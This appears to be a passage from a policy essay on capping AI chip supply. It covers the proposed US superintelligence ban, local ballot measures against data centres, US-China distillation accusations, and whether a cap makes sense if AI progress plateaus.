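In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). That ban would target the software feedback loop but leave companies free to buy more chips. Sanders has also called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would limit compute directly, though only in the United States.

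Local voters have done more than Congress to obstruct data centres. On 3 November they sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 ballot measures in ten states, as Political Wire reports in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). These complaints have nothing to do with superintelligence, so people would still have them during a plateau, and opposition might grow as more data centres went up. But such votes only slow construction and don't cap it, because a company that loses in one town can build in another town or another country. A government also could not offer them to China as a concession.

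Industry pushes against a cap, since companies that have committed trillions of dollars to data centres need customers for them. But while a cap would hurt chipmakers, whose income depends on new sales, it could raise the value of chips that cloud companies already own. Owners of taxi licences often oppose new licences for the same reason. Some large AI companies might therefore accept a cap that protected them from new competitors. Their support would help it pass, though the protection would make it harder to defend as fair.

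The dispute over distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, adds to the distrust. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

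If the official is right, a lead in chips gives only a short-lived lead in ability, because a rival can copy much of the result. That makes A smaller and ought to make restraint easier. But the accusation itself makes restraint harder by lowering p, the confidence each country has in the other. American politicians who think China is stealing their models will be reluctant to trust its declarations about chips.

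### If superintelligence is not near

Some critics think chip limits solve a problem that does not exist. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that decisions about chip controls depend largely on whether AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence or plateaus for a long time. They favoured tighter controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) agrees that the decision depends on this but opposes tighter controls. It argues that delaying China by a few years would be very valuable if superintelligence were close and needed chips that only America could supply. If superintelligence is not close, controls mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and help Chinese chipmakers replace them.

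That February article claimed that scaling had "hit a wall" and produced only modest gains, but time horizons and scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen sharply. Its doubts about ever-larger training runs are better supported, since Anthropic's Jared Kaplan also credits most recent progress to algorithms. The article is also still right that the case for denying chips to China would be weaker if a plateau arrived and seemed likely to last.

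A mutual limit would avoid the loss that worries Brookings most, because neither country could take the other's customers. But it would also slow economic growth, and that loss could be far larger, especially if AI on the plateau is very useful. Suppose mildly superhuman AI could raise growth to 10% a year, and a cap on chips held it to 5%. After ten years, the world economy would be 37% smaller than it could have been, and some people would have died of diseases that a richer world could have cured.

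Critics who see AI as a normal technology add that guarding against superintelligence means putting chips under central control. That could conflict with guarding against terrorists, criminals and monopolies, which may require making AI widely available so that defenders have it too. Enforcement also gives officials new powers of search and seizure that they could abuse.

In a related complaint, one reader would have felt better about Plan A if it had said more about a world in which self-improvement stalls or slows down, but allows that the plan could probably adapt. Another doubts this, because the plan concentrates political power and would keep doing so even if the danger never came. Defenders reply that an unnecessary slowdown would delay progress by a few years, whereas an unchecked takeoff could kill everyone. That argument is persuasive for a short pause, but much less so for a cap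 that lasts decades.

One sceptical reader would support some form of international agreement if AI pushes yearly economic growth above 10%, puts more than 20% of workers out of a job or poses a proven threat on the scale of a bioweapon. This is a reasonable compromise, but the economic thresholds are badly chosen. Mildly superhuman AI and robots could produce 10% growth without becoming any more capable, while an intelligence explosion inside a few companies might be over before the growth figures were published.

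A threshold based on chips would give earlier warning of a hardware takeoff. Governments could agree in advance, for example, to cap production if the world's AI computing power began to double every six months. Sceptics would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this if they were right about slow progress. The deal would still require an accurate count of the world's chips, and a government that was ahead as the threshold approached would have a strong reason to dispute the count.
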